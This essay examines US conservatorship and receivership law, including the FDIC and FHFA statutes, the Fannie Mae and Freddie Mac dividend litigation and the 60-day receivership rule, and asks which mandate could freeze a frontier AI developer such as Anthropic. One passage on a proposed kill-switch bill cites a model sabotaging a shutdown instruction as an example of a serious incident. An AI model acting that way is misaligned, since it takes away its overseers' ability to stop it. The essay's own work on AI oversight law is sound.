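# Conservator or receiver: preserving a firm, liquidating it, and which mandate could freeze a frontier AI developer

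## What conservators and receivers are, and what a freeze would ask of them

When a bank or similar financial firm is failing, United States law lets officials take control of it from its managers. A conservator carries on the firm's business while working to make it sound and solvent again, whereas a receiver closes the firm, sells what it owns and pays its creditors.

Conservators and receivers are both custodians, the general word for any official or appointee who takes control of a firm under legal authority. They differ in their mandate, which is the goal the law sets for a custodian and the powers and limits that go with it. A government would face the same choice of mandate if it decided to halt a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, and wanted neither to destroy nor to run what the company had built. Bank and housing-finance law is a natural place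 to look for a template because it has well-developed rules for taking over a firm at short notice.

### Insolvency, going concerns and liquidation

A firm is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth, or when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. A firm can meet one condition without the other. For example, a company with valuable land and patents may have no cash for Friday's wages. An insolvent firm can still be a going concern, which is a business that is operating and expected to continue, and creditors often recover more if it stays one. A railroad with crews, timetables and regular shippers will usually earn more than its rails and engines would fetch at auction. The alternative is liquidation, in which someone sells the assets and pays the creditors in a fixed order, then the owners if any money is left.

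Most American companies that reorganize or liquidate do so under the Bankruptcy Code, before a judge. In Chapter 11, a firm reorganizes its debts and keeps operating, while in Chapter 7 a trustee sells its assets. A conservator's aim is therefore close to that of Chapter 11, and a receiver's is close to that of Chapter 7. The bigger differences are in who starts the process and who controls it, which the Congressional Research Service compared in its January 2010 report, *Insolvency of Systemically Significant Financial Companies (SSFCs)*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits and takes over failed banks. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) is the conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from lenders.

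| | Aim | Who starts it | Who runs the firm | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatorship | Restore the firm and carry on its business | Regulators | The conservator, usually the FDIC or FHFA | Courts, in a few situations |
| Receivership of a bank | Sell the assets and pay claims | Regulators | The receiver, usually the FDIC | Courts, in a few situations |
| Chapter 11 | Reorganize debts and keep the business going | Managers or creditors | Usually the existing managers | A bankruptcy judge |
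| Chapter 7 | Sell the assets and pay creditors | Managers or creditors | A trustee | A bankruptcy judge |

### Why banks have their own regime

President Van Buren proposed a separate insolvency law for banks in 1837, and some version of one has existed since the National Bank Act of 1864. Most of the reasons the Congressional Research Service collected for treating banks separately concern the public's reliance on them. Banks hold a large part of the public's wealth and move its payments, and their assets are so liquid that a run or a dishonest insider can empty them quickly. Public money has also been at risk since 1933, because the federal government backs the fund that insures deposits.

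Ordinary liquidation had also served depositors badly. According to the FDIC's chapter on its role as receiver, depositors between 1865 and 1933 generally waited with the other creditors while a receiver sold off the bank. At the federal level that took about six years on average, and in at least one case 21. More than 1,200 banks failed and went through liquidation from 1921 through 1930. Their depositors got back, on average, 62 percent of their money at state banks and 58 percent at federally chartered ones. There were also complaints that officials handed out receiverships as political favors and that the recipients dragged out the work to collect larger commissions, a concern that also matters when designing a custodian for a long standstill.

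Under the regime that Congress built in response, regulators decide when to appoint a custodian, and they can act without notice or a hearing and before a firm is insolvent. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency* (2009) lists grounds that include hiding the books, willfully violating a final cease-and-desist order, and being in an unsafe condition to do business. These powers matter for AI because a government might want to stop a developer that is solvent and growing fast. Bankruptcy offers little in that case, since creditors can generally force a firm into it only after a default and the managers of a thriving company have little reason to file.

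### How the two names changed their meaning

In the nineteenth century, receivers often kept businesses open. When a railroad could not pay its bondholders, a federal court would appoint a receiver to run it, because neither the creditors nor the towns along the line would gain from tearing up the track. The receiver ran the trains, met the payroll and borrowed new money that ranked ahead of the old debts, while the bondholders bargained over a plan to reduce what the company owed. In 1884 the Wabash railroad itself asked a court to appoint receivers, shortly before it would have missed an interest payment. After the panic of 1893, about a quarter of the country's railroad mileage was in receivership. Chapter 11 bankruptcy developed from these cases.

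By contrast, a national bank's receiver sold the bank's assets and closed its books, under the supervision of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official in charge of national banks. The Bank Conservation Act, part of the emergency legislation of March 1933, added a milder option. It let the Comptroller appoint a conservator to take possession of a bank's books and assets and conserve them until someone decided whether the bank would reopen, be reorganized or go to a receiver. The conservator could release part of the old deposits and accept new ones, provided the new money stayed separate. The job was more to hold the bank's assets than to run the bank, and it was arguably closer to a freeze than the modern conservator's job is.

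In 1989, after hundreds of savings-and-loan associations (also called thrifts) had collapsed, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA), which gave the FDIC most of its present powers as conservator and receiver. The act also set up a temporary agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, which dealt with 747 failed thrifts and put most of them into conservatorship until it closed or sold them. The Congressional Research Service says an FDIC conservatorship may show that the agency hopes to save a bank, or only that it had to act before it could investigate. The FDIC has seldom served as conservator. It had done so only once when it wrote its chapter, some years before the 2008 financial crisis.

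The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008 (HERA) extended the use of conservators and receivers beyond banking. Until then, no statute had clearly provided for the insolvency of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, although the two companies owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages. HERA created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and gave it powers that closely follow the FDIC's. Less than six weeks after the act became law, the Treasury announced that the FHFA had become conservator of both companies. Congress can evidently write such a law for a handful of named firms when it is alarmed enough, though in this case it had the FDIC's statute to copy.

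A proposal to put a company "into receivership" leaves open whether the business would continue or be wound up. A railroad receiver in 1890 kept the railroad running. A bank receiver today winds up the bank, but may transfer the parts worth keeping to a successor entity, a new and usually temporary company that continues to operate them.

### What a frontier AI developer holds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its filings show in unusual detail what a frontier AI developer owns and owes. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. If it became insolvent, it would go through bankruptcy under the Bankruptcy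 Code like an ordinary business, because it is neither a bank nor a housing-finance company.

A frontier AI developer differs from other businesses mainly in its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and nobody can reliably retrieve a leaked copy. The bank analogy holds fairly well here, because the valuable asset can be moved out in an afternoon. The developer also has records, such as training code, data, test results and logs, without which a new team would struggle to check or improve a model. Its staff know how these pieces fit together, and they are free to resign.

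The company also needs computing power, which accounts for most of its obligations. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 30, 2027. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier estimate of $518 billion, that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80 percent of the spending or would owe it regardless of use. The two totals are defined differently, so the 80 percent figure cannot be applied to the larger one.

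Anthropic's paid service brought in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.3 billion in the first six. That leaves about $16.9 billion for the third quarter, a pace of roughly $68 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, the next year's commitments would slightly exceed it. The company's share sale would bring in about $117 billion after costs if the underwriters used their full option to buy extra shares, according to the prospectus cited in Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever*. That would cover the first year's commitments and part of the second's.

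Serving customers accounts for the smaller part of Anthropic's computing bill. According to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude. A custodian could in principle stop the research and leave the service running, since the service earns far more than it costs to provide. But those earnings may not last. More than 80 percent of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, and a developer that released nothing new would probably gradually lose customers to rivals that did.

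### The three demands of a freeze

A freeze means stopping a developer's frontier training and new deployment while keeping its weights and records secure and preserving its ability to restart. Whoever carries it out must meet three requirements.

A freeze would require the developer to start no new frontier training runs, end those in progress and release no new models. It would not cover the existing paid service unless the order says otherwise. It is less clear whether it would cover the company's internal use of its models. Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If a custodian halted the training runs but let engineers keep using the company's best model, much of the research might continue.

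A freeze would require the conservator or receiver to **secure the assets**. They would have to prevent anyone from stealing, copying, deleting or secretly using the weights, and keep the records intact. Selling the weights would also violate this requirement, unless the buyer accepted the same restrictions. They could not secure weights the developer had already published.

**The company has to be able to resume if the government lifts the freeze.** It therefore needs to keep enough of its staff and its access to enough computing power, and somebody has to pay for both while the company has nothing new to sell.

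The demands of a freeze conflict with one another. Restricting access to the weights more tightly leaves fewer engineers able to keep their knowledge of them current, and the longer the work stops, the more it costs to keep a restart possible. The demands also fit awkwardly with both mandates. A conservator has to carry on the business, but a freeze forbids the work that uses most of a frontier developer's computing. A receiver can stop that work on the first day but must then find buyers.

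### Whether any law extends these offices to AI

Congress wrote the conservatorship and receivership statutes for financial firms. News coverage up to mid-November 2026 shows no enacted law, and no bill, that would place a conservator or receiver over an AI developer. A minor state bill could have escaped the press, so the point is provisional. (Courts can also appoint a receiver to hold property during a lawsuit, whatever the owner's trade.)

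The closest federal bill is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026 (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. After a serious incident, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to restrict, suspend or shut down the system. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, preserve the weights and operating records, and then submit to audits and inspections. These duties would meet part of the first two requirements of a freeze. The third is paying for the staff and computing while the system is off, and in Anadolu's account the bill gives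 no one that task.

Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, federal judges in Washington could halt a model at the Commerce Department's request if the model posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. In California, where the governor had asked state agencies for recommendations, Anthropic suggested letting the attorney general ask a court to pause a dangerous model's deployment, internal use or further development. OpenAI preferred requiring developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them. The Russian technology site iXBT compared the two submissions in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026).

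In October 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a nonbinding resolution against federal bailouts of AI companies. Under it, an insolvent developer would go through existing Chapter 11 or Chapter 7 bankruptcy (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*).

The stop orders in these proposals leave the developer's managers in place and rely on them to carry out the stop. There is a good case for this, because the managers know the systems and an order costs the government far less than a takeover. It works less well if the government distrusts the managers, or if the company runs out of money during the pause and creditors begin to claim its assets. In either case someone else has to take control of the company, and their mandate would determine what they may do with it.

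## What the statutes tell each custodian to do

Congress wrote both mandates into title 12 of the U.S. Code, which covers banks and banking. Section 4617, *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, gives the FHFA its powers over Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are regional lenders that supply money to mortgage lenders. Section 1821, *Insurance Funds*, gives the FDIC its powers over banks and thrifts with insured deposits. The two sections share most of their wording, with a few differences.

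Under both statutes, the custodian takes over every right and power of the firm on appointment, including those of its shareholders, officers and directors. It can therefore act without a board meeting or a shareholder vote. The custodian may also hand particular jobs back to the people who held them. For example, a conservator of Fannie Mae could leave the chief executive in place and still overrule any decision that person makes. No other federal or state agency can direct how the FHFA or the FDIC uses these powers.

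### Shared powers and separate ones

The main powers divide as follows, with the agency's name wherever the two statutes differ.

| Both offices | Conservator only | Receiver only |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the firm's assets and operate it | Take action necessary to make the firm sound and solvent | Put the firm into liquidation and turn its assets into money (FHFA "shall", FDIC "may") |
| Preserve and conserve the firm's assets | Take action appropriate to carry on the business and preserve its assets | Set up a successor entity |
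| Transfer or sell assets and liabilities (the FDIC may also merge the bank with another) | Pause lawsuits for up to 45 days | Pause lawsuits for up to 90 days |
| Pay valid debts and repudiate burdensome contracts | FDIC: the bank's usual regulator continues to supervise it | Decide which creditors' claims to allow |

Both custodians may operate the firm, preserve its assets and sell them. A receiver may run the business for a time, and a conservator may sell parts of it. Under section 4617, the FHFA may "transfer or sell any asset or liability" in either role without anyone's consent. The FDIC has a similar power, but it needs the approval of the bank's federal regulator before transferring anything to another existing bank.

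Both statutes, in almost identical wording, authorize only a conservator to put the firm in a "sound and solvent condition". A receiver doesn't need that power, because the old firm is not supposed to survive. The difference in purpose also affects the shared powers to some extent. Either custodian may perform the firm's functions only where they are "consistent with the appointment as conservator or receiver". Under that limit, it would be hard to justify a receiver running a bank for years with no plan to close or sell it.

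Each statute uses the words "preserve and conserve" twice, once among the powers that conservators and receivers share and once in the conservator's own clause, directly after the power to carry on the business. A receiver can use the shared power to look after assets until it finds a buyer. Neither statute creates an office solely to preserve a firm's assets, which is roughly what a freeze would need. Congress would have to take the preserving power from these lists and write a new mandate based on it.

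When they sell, both custodians must also obtain the highest net present value, which is the total price discounted for any money that arrives later. They must keep losses low, make sure that buyers compete, and treat bidders fairly and consistently. Section 1821 adds the public goal of keeping homes available and affordable for people with low and moderate incomes. No similar provision addresses whether a buyer is trustworthy. If Congress copied these duties into a law on AI developers, a custodian who wanted to refuse the highest bidder for a set of model weights would find little in the law to justify the refusal.

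### "May" and "shall"

As conservator, the FHFA "may" act to restore the firm, but as receiver it "shall" place the firm in liquidation. In a statute, "may" usually gives permission and "shall" usually imposes a duty, so Congress seems to have permitted the conservator to rescue the firm and required the receiver to liquidate it. Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac later asked the courts whether a conservator with permission to rescue a firm may do something else instead.

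The order to liquidate leaves the FHFA free to choose the method. It may sell assets one by one or move them to a successor, called a limited-life regulated entity in section 4617. If the failed firm is Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the FHFA probably has to create a successor, because the detailed provisions on successors use "shall", although the general list of powers uses "may".

A successor to Fannie Mae would work like this:

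1. The FHFA creates the new company, which immediately takes over Fannie Mae's federal charter. The receiver has no power to revoke that charter.
2. The FHFA appoints a board of five to ten directors.
3. The FHFA chooses which assets and debts to move across. The debts may not exceed the assets, so the new company is solvent on paper when it starts.
4. The FHFA winds up the new company within two years, or within five if the Director grants all three of the one-year extensions available. The company can avoid this if the FHFA sells at least 80 percent of its stock to other buyers.

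Liquidation in this form ends the old company, but a new one can go on buying and guaranteeing mortgages under the same charter. Five years might be long enough for many freezes, but the process has to end in a sale or a closure, so the receiver would spend the freeze preparing for one or the other.

The statute is more permissive with the FDIC as receiver, which "may" place a bank in liquidation and sell its assets, "having due regard to the conditions of credit in the locality". This more likely gives the FDIC a choice of method and timing than permission to hold a failed bank and sell nothing, though the clause read alone could allow either. Section 1821 also provides that the FDIC becomes receiver when a regulator appoints one "for the purpose of liquidation or winding up" a federally chartered bank. The choice of method and timing could matter in a town with few other lenders, where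 selling every loan at once would do harm.

The statutes also differ slightly in whose interests the custodian may consider. The FHFA may take any authorized action that it thinks is in the best interests of the firm or the FHFA itself. The FDIC may consider the interests of the bank, its depositors and the FDIC itself. Neither list includes shareholders or the general public. A law for AI developers would presumably have to add the public, since a freeze would be for their benefit.

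### A conservator may sell the whole business

A conservator may sell a firm as well as run it, according to the conference report on FIRREA, the 1989 law. In a conference report, a joint committee explains the common text it agreed on after the House and Senate passed different versions of a bill. The FIRREA report stated that a conservator "operates or disposes of an institution as a going concern", and it left liquidation to the receiver.

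A conservator may therefore sell the entire business, as long as it is still operating when the buyer gets it. The sentence is a committee's explanation, not part of the statute, so it is only evidence of what Congress meant, and it concerns banks and thrifts. Still, it fits the statute's text, which lets conservators transfer assets and sets duties for them when they sell. Congress reused the same clauses for the FHFA in 2008.

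A conservator could sell a frontier AI developer to a rival with its weights, staff and computing contracts intact. That sale would be fully consistent with preserving the firm as a going concern, and research could resume the next day.

The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit quoted the conference report in *Resolution Trust Corporation v. Cedarminn Building Limited Partnership* (1992), a case about a thrift that had both a conservator and a receiver. Midwest Federal, in Minneapolis, had sold nineteen branches to investors and leased them back at more than five times the market rent. The sales made its income look healthy for a while. Regulators declared it insolvent in February 1989 and appointed a conservator. In May they moved its assets and debts to a new thrift, also in conservatorship, and the Resolution Trust Corporation became the new thrift's conservator that August.

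The Resolution Trust Corporation first tried to sell the thrift as a whole. When the talks failed, it sold the deposits to other institutions in October 1990, became receiver on October 5, and repudiated the leases on October 29. The investors argued that it should have decided about the leases much earlier, while it was conservator. The court rejected this, partly because the two offices have different missions. It wrote that a conservator "needs an open door" and a receiver does not, so a conservator trying to keep customers might need a branch that a receiver would close.

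The investors also argued that the distinction between conservators and receivers was mostly theoretical. They cited a federal trial court in Florida, which had observed that the Resolution Trust Corporation switched thrifts between the two so often that the change could amount to little more than signing papers. The Eighth Circuit accepted that an agency might put off its decisions indefinitely, but it called this view of the distinction "cavalier".

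Both courts were partly right. The two offices have different aims, but that difference protects a firm less when one agency can move it from one office to the other. If the FDIC has appointed itself conservator of a state-chartered bank under one provision of section 1821, it can replace itself with a receiver without notice or a hearing. Anyone designing a custodian for an AI developer would have to decide who may change the custodian's mandate, and on what evidence.

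### The grounds for appointing a custodian

Before 2008, regulators could appoint a conservator for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac but not a receiver. They needed one of four grounds and a finding that no satisfactory alternative was available, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress replaced these rules with the twelve grounds in section 4617, which fall into five groups.

| Kind of ground | What the regulator must find | Could a solvent firm meet it? |
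|---|---|---|
| Financial weakness | Assets below obligations; likely inability to pay debts; losses that will use up nearly all the firm's capital; too little capital, with no adequate plan or prospect of repair; critically low capital | Yes, except for assets below obligations |
| Unsafe practice | An unsafe or unsound condition to do business; a practice that has drained the firm's assets or earnings, or is likely to weaken it | Yes |
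| Lawbreaking | Willful violation of a final cease-and-desist order; a violation that has drained the firm or is likely to weaken it; a conviction for money laundering or a related offense | Yes |
| Concealment | Hiding books, records or assets, or refusing an inspection | Yes |
| Consent | A resolution of the board, shareholders or members | Yes |

Some grounds belong in two rows because Congress put unsafe practices and violations of law in the same clause. The FDIC's list has the same structure but adds one ground, for a bank that loses its deposit insurance.

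Only one of the FHFA's twelve grounds requires a firm to already owe more than it owns. The others about financial weakness concern a firm heading for trouble. Capital is the amount by which a firm's assets exceed its debts, and regulators set a minimum for it, so a firm can fall below the minimum while it is still solvent. A firm with $100 billion of assets and $99 billion of debts is solvent, but a fall of just over 1 percent in the value of its assets would make it insolvent.

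A firm with plenty of capital and cash could still be placed under a custodian for unsafe practices, lawbreaking or concealment, or by its own consent. But most of these grounds would fit an AI developer badly. The clauses on unsafe practices and violations of law mostly concern damage to the firm, such as insolvency or a loss of earnings. The FDIC may also act when a practice would seriously harm depositors or the insurance fund, but neither statute makes danger to the public a ground. A developer could release a model that helped criminals attack hospitals, profit from the sales, and remain financially sound by banking standards.

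The cease-and-desist ground would transfer more easily. It applies when a firm willfully violates a final order, regardless of the firm's finances. A legislature could let a regulator order a halt to training, then allow a takeover if the developer deliberately disobeyed. The concealment ground would also be useful against a developer that refused to show inspectors its records or tell them where it kept copies of its weights.

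The same grounds apply to conservatorship and receivership, and the FHFA's Director may choose either one for "reorganizing, rehabilitating, or winding up" the firm. Section 4617 does not require the Director to try conservatorship first, so on the text alone, a profitable company that hid its books could go straight to a receiver. The Director would need a strong reason to do that, but the reason would have to come from judgment or politics.

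When a bank is failing, both its regulator and the FDIC take part in the decision between conservatorship and receivership. A federal bank's regulator may offer the conservatorship to the FDIC, and the FDIC may decline it. If the regulator appoints a receiver to liquidate the bank, the receiver must be the FDIC. The FDIC can also appoint itself conservator or receiver to reduce a loss to the insurance fund. Before a regulator appoints a conservator because a bank has too little capital, the regulator must get the FDIC's consent or give it 48 hours' notice, which leaves the FDIC time to choose receivership instead.

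Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would have 30 days after an appointment to sue to remove the FHFA as custodian. The court would decide on the merits, and either dismiss the case or order the FHFA's removal. Directors who consent to an appointment in good faith are not liable to shareholders or creditors for doing so. This protection makes consent more likely, and it might also appeal to a developer's board that wanted to stop but feared a shareholder lawsuit.

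### The 60-day rule

The Director's freedom to choose between the offices ends if a firm stays in bad enough condition for long enough. Under section 4617(a)(4), the Director must appoint the FHFA as receiver after determining in writing that either of two things is true now and has been true for the preceding 60 calendar days:

- The firm's assets are less than its obligations.
- The firm is not generally paying its debts as they fall due, leaving aside debts that it disputes in good faith.

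Appointing a receiver immediately ends any conservatorship. Once the Director had made the finding, a conservator's progress or request for another month would not be a reason to delay the appointment.

The rule depends on someone checking, and the checks follow a set schedule only for critically undercapitalized firms, meaning those with capital below the lowest regulatory threshold. For these firms, the Director must make a written determination within 30 days and at least once in every 30-day period after that.

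Take an invented housing-finance company that owes $498 billion throughout 2027. The dates assume that the 30-day periods follow one another without gaps.

| Date | Event | Days since the shortfall began |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Assets fall to $499 billion, and the company becomes critically undercapitalized | – |
| March 10 | The Director appoints the FHFA as conservator | – |
| March 15 | Assets fall to $495 billion, $3 billion less than the company owes | 0 |
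| March 31 | Deadline for the first determination; the 60-day test is not met | 16 |
| April 30 | Deadline for the second determination; the test is still not met | 46 |
| May 14 | First day on which the company can meet the test | 60 |
| May 30 | Deadline for the third determination | 76 |

If the Director makes the third determination between May 14 and May 30 and finds that the shortfall has continued, the FHFA must become receiver. But the Director might make it on May 3, only 49 days into the shortfall. The next determination would not be due until June 29, day 106 of the shortfall. A Director who wants to save the company can therefore delay receivership somewhat, even though the rule is mandatory.

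The Director also has some discretion over the numbers, because the value of the company's loans and securities is partly a matter of opinion. A $3 billion shortfall is about 0.6 percent of its assets, and a slightly more optimistic estimate of house prices could remove it.

New money would stop the count more reliably. Suppose the Treasury bought $5 billion of the company's preferred stock on April 20. Assets would rise to $500 billion, while obligations would stay at $498 billion because stock is not a debt. If a shortfall occurred later, the 60-day count would start over. The Congressional Research Service reported that when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went into conservatorship in 2008, the Treasury agreed to buy up to $100 billion of preferred stock in each. A conservator can therefore avoid the 60-day rule for as long as a backer is able and willing to provide enough money.

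The test for unpaid debts would be the bigger danger for an AI developer under a similar law, since a freeze could reduce its revenue while its computing bills continued. The firm must be failing to pay its debts "generally", so one late invoice would not meet the test, but two months of unpaid bills to its main cloud providers could well do so. The law would then require a sale of the developer's assets, even though the government's freeze had caused the missed payments.

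Fannie Mae was far from triggering the asset test at the end of 2025, when its net worth was $109 billion, according to HousingWire. Section 4617 sets a time limit for a successor entity but none for a conservatorship. Susan Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, doubted that anyone in 2008 expected Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to be in conservatorship 18 years later (Delouya, 2026, *Trump administration’s plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie*). The latest attempt to return them to private control had collapsed by November, according to Pascus (2026) in *How the push to privatization fell apart*.

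## Is a conservator bound to preserve the firm? The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cases

Under the statutes, a conservator "may" make a firm sound and solvent, though people often say that it must. The difference became important in August 2012, when the FHFA, as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, agreed to send nearly all of the two companies' net worth to the Treasury every quarter. Shareholders sued, arguing that this amounted to liquidation. Courts twice held that the FHFA had the power to do it, although a jury later found that it had treated the shareholders unfairly and awarded them damages. A freeze would raise a similar question, since a conservator who halted an AI developer's main work would not be restoring the firm to financial health.

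### How the Treasury came to take the profits

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost more in 2008 than they had earned in the previous 37 years combined, according to the Supreme Court's *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), although both were still solvent. The FHFA became their conservator on September 6, 2008. A day later it signed agreements on their behalf that committed the Treasury to supply up to $100 billion to each company, which could draw on the money in any quarter when its debts exceeded its assets. In return, the Treasury received from each company:

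- Senior preferred stock, which ranks ahead of all the other shares.
- A liquidation preference, which is the sum the Treasury would collect before other shareholders if the company closed. It started at $1 billion and rose by a dollar for every dollar the company drew.
- A cash dividend of 10 percent of that preference each year, payable quarterly.
- The right to buy up to 79.9 percent of the common stock at a nominal price.

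The agreements also barred the companies from paying dividends to anyone else without the Treasury's consent.

The first commitment proved too small. The Treasury doubled it in May 2009, and in December it promised as much money as the companies needed through 2012. By the middle of 2012 the companies had drawn $187.5 billion, of which they had used $26 billion to pay dividends to the Treasury.

Including the initial $1 billion for each company, the Treasury's preference stood at about $189.5 billion, so the companies owed it about $19 billion a year in dividends. If they had earned nothing for a year and borrowed the whole dividend, the preference would have risen to about $208 billion and the next year's dividend to almost $21 billion. The limit on the Treasury's commitment was due to return at the end of 2012. After that, each dollar borrowed to pay a dividend would leave one dollar less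 to cover losses.

The Third Amendment, which the FHFA and the Treasury signed on August 17, 2012, replaced the 10 percent dividend with a quarterly payment of each company's net worth above a reserve. The reserve began at $3 billion and was to fall to zero by 2018. Under the initial reserve, a company with a net worth of $8 billion at the end of a quarter would pay the Treasury $5 billion. The companies would never again have to borrow to pay a dividend, but they also could not build up capital in good quarters.

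| Year | Paid to the Treasury | Approximate dividend under the old formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $130 billion | $19 billion |
| 2014 | Just over $40 billion | $19 billion |
| 2015 | $15.8 billion | $19 billion |
| 2016 | Almost $15 billion | $19 billion |

Over the four years, the companies paid at least $124 billion more than they would have owed under the old formula. The new formula cost them less in 2015 and 2016, when their results were weaker, but those savings offset little of the extra they paid in 2013. The difference had reached $151.2 billion by the end of 2022, according to Senior Judge Ginsburg's later decision on damages in *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2026). None of this money reduced the Treasury's preference. The companies' other shares lost about $1.6 billion in value on the day of the announcement.

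### The shareholders' argument

A group of hedge funds, mutual funds and insurance companies argued that the FHFA was behaving like a receiver. In their view, a conservator had to conserve Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's assets and rehabilitate the two firms, but the FHFA was emptying them every quarter. It had also skipped the steps a receiver must take, such as publishing a notice to creditors and giving them a way to settle disputed claims.

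They also disputed the official reason for the amendment. In July and August 2012, Fannie Mae had shown the FHFA and the Treasury forecasts in which the two companies would need less than $9 billion of new Treasury money to pay their dividends through 2022. The companies might also soon add large tax assets to their books, raising their net worth. On these figures there was little danger of a debt spiral, and the Treasury had claimed the profits just as they returned. The Treasury replied that both companies had told investors they did not expect to be able to pay the 10 percent dividend over the long term.

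The shareholders first had to overcome a bar on injunctions. Under section 4617(f), no court may "restrain or affect" the FHFA's use of its powers as conservator or receiver, but the bar does not protect actions that go beyond those powers. The dispute about dividends therefore became a test of the conservator's mandate, because the shareholders had to show that a conservator had no authority to make the amendment, not just that the amendment was unwise or unfair.

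### Permission without a duty

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one against the shareholders on this point in *Perry Capital LLC v. Mnuchin* (2017). The majority relied heavily on the contrast between the conservator's "may" and the receiver's "shall". It concluded that the statute permits the FHFA to preserve the companies' assets and return the companies to private operation, but doesn't impose a duty to do so that courts can enforce. It reasoned that Congress could have written "may only" if it had wanted to confine a conservator to those goals.

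The majority would have reached the same result even if the FHFA had a duty to preserve assets. Such a duty would not require it to return the companies to their former condition, in which they built up capital and paid dividends to all shareholders. The original 2008 agreements had already let the Treasury block everyone else's dividends, and the shareholders had not challenged those agreements. Renegotiating a dividend and securing access to capital were also ordinary tasks for a conservator.

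The court gave little weight to the FHFA's aims. A conservator may take otherwise lawful steps "even with a receivership mind", because the safeguards for creditors apply only when a firm is actually in liquidation. The majority also noted that a conservatorship sometimes comes before a receivership, so a conservator must be able to prepare for one.

The majority looked at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business activity to decide whether they were being liquidated. In the four years after the amendment, the two companies bought at least 11 million mortgages, and Fannie Mae issued more than $1.5 trillion of mortgage-backed securities. A firm in liquidation would not have taken on new business at that rate.

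### The dissent: each mandate as a limit

Judge Brown agreed that a conservator does not have to succeed. She thought Congress used the word "may" because it knew that a rescue could fail and did not want to make failure unlawful. It does not follow that a conservator may work against the rescue.

Brown began with the word "or" in the statute. The Director may appoint the FHFA as conservator or receiver, so it can hold only one office at a time. Brown argued that when the FHFA uses a power common to both offices, it must do so for the purposes of the office it holds. She also cited a clause that lets the FHFA exercise the powers given to conservators and receivers "respectively". She denied that there could be a hybrid custodian, free to run a firm however it liked until formal liquidation.

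The history of the wording supported her view. By the time Congress reused the FDIC's clauses for the FHFA, several appeals courts had read them as giving conservators and receivers separate missions. When Congress borrows a legal term, courts usually assume it also adopts the term's settled meaning. In general law, a conservator is a kind of guardian who looks after someone else's property and may not profit from it.

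The majority had relied partly on a clause that lets the FHFA act in its own best interests. Brown answered that the clause covers only actions the statute otherwise authorizes. She accepted that it allowed some self-dealing, for example to protect the taxpayers who had lent the money, but did not think it released the FHFA from its other duties. The FDIC has almost the same clause, and courts had still required it to act within its role.

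She then compared the FHFA's conduct with official statements:

- In September 2008, the FHFA's Director, James Lockhart, described conservatorship as a way to stabilize the companies and return them to normal business.
- In June 2011, an FHFA rule explained that letting a company pay out its capital during a conservatorship would be inconsistent with the agency's statutory goals.
- In August 2012, the Treasury called the Third Amendment a step toward "responsibly winding down" the companies.
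- In April 2013, the FHFA's Acting Director told Congress that the arrangement would reinforce the notion that they would not be rebuilding capital.

"Winding up" is part of a receiver's job, so the two agencies had come close to describing a receivership themselves. By the end of 2015 the companies had paid the Treasury $241.2 billion, far more than the $187.5 billion they had drawn, and still owed the full amount. (The majority noted that dividends had not reduced the debt under the original agreements either, and Brown had accepted those as lawful.)

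Brown also warned that if a conservator can take a company's profits without court review, investors will charge more to fund other regulated firms and may refuse altogether in a crisis. A law that exposed AI developers to such a conservator could likewise raise their cost of capital long before anyone used it.

Her forecast that the companies had no hope of surviving past 2018 was less successful than her reading of the text, since they are still operating. But they gained some protection only because the Treasury changed the terms. It restored the $3 billion reserves in December 2017 and raised them in September 2019 to $25 billion for Fannie Mae and $20 billion for Freddie Mac. Each concession came with an equal increase in the Treasury's preference.

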